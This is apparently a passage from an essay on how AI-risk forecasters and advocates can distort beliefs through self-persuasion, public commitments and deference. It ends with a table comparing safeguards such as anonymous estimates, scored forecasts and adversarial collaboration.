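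Honest speakers can still persuade themselves. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and spends a year collecting arguments for it may end up at 30% without having seen new evidence about AI, and would be stating their real belief both times.

A candid message can also mislead the people who repeat it. The titles of Soares and Yudkowsky's book and of *AI 2027* both left out caveats that their authors gave elsewhere. Colleagues can double-count a sincere forecast as easily as a strategic one.

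Candour could also make it harder for people to back away from public commitments. Those who announce a dramatic estimate have a past statement to defend, which is one of the conditions under which Tetlock found accountability harmful. They can reduce this pressure by publishing a date for reviewing the estimate and by treating revision as normal. Officials might also stop inviting someone whose views they consider extreme, although the endorsements of Soares and Yudkowsky's book suggest that advocates sometimes exaggerate this danger.

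A speaker who has good reason to talk about a lesser worry can say that it is not their main one. For example, a researcher could tell a committee, "I am most worried about losing control of AI, but your committee is responsible for bioweapons, so I will talk about those." Then neither the committee nor a colleague who later reads the transcript will mistake bioweapons for the researcher's main worry.

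| Safeguard | Route it could block | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses or considering the opposite | Self-persuasion | Mixed, with no benefit for practising lawyers | A few minutes |
| Explaining one's reasoning to people of unknown views | Self-persuasion and public commitments | Moderate, mostly from experiments | Time from independent reviewers |
| Anonymous first estimates | Deference | Moderate | Slower decisions |
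| Scored forecasts | Deference | Weak for long-term risks | Years of waiting for results |
| Numbers beside probability words | Press coverage | Good for readers' understanding | False precision |
| Full estimates and dated corrections | Press coverage | Limited | Regular updates |
| The proposed research code | Deference and press coverage | Only the scoring tested | Paperwork and outside checks |
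| Separate campaign and research budgets | Recruitment and funding | Weak, from another industry | Extra staff and less contact |
| Adversarial collaboration | Deference and funding | Clarified disagreements but changed few views | Many hours of expert time |
| Full candour | Parts of several routes | Untested | Possible loss of access |
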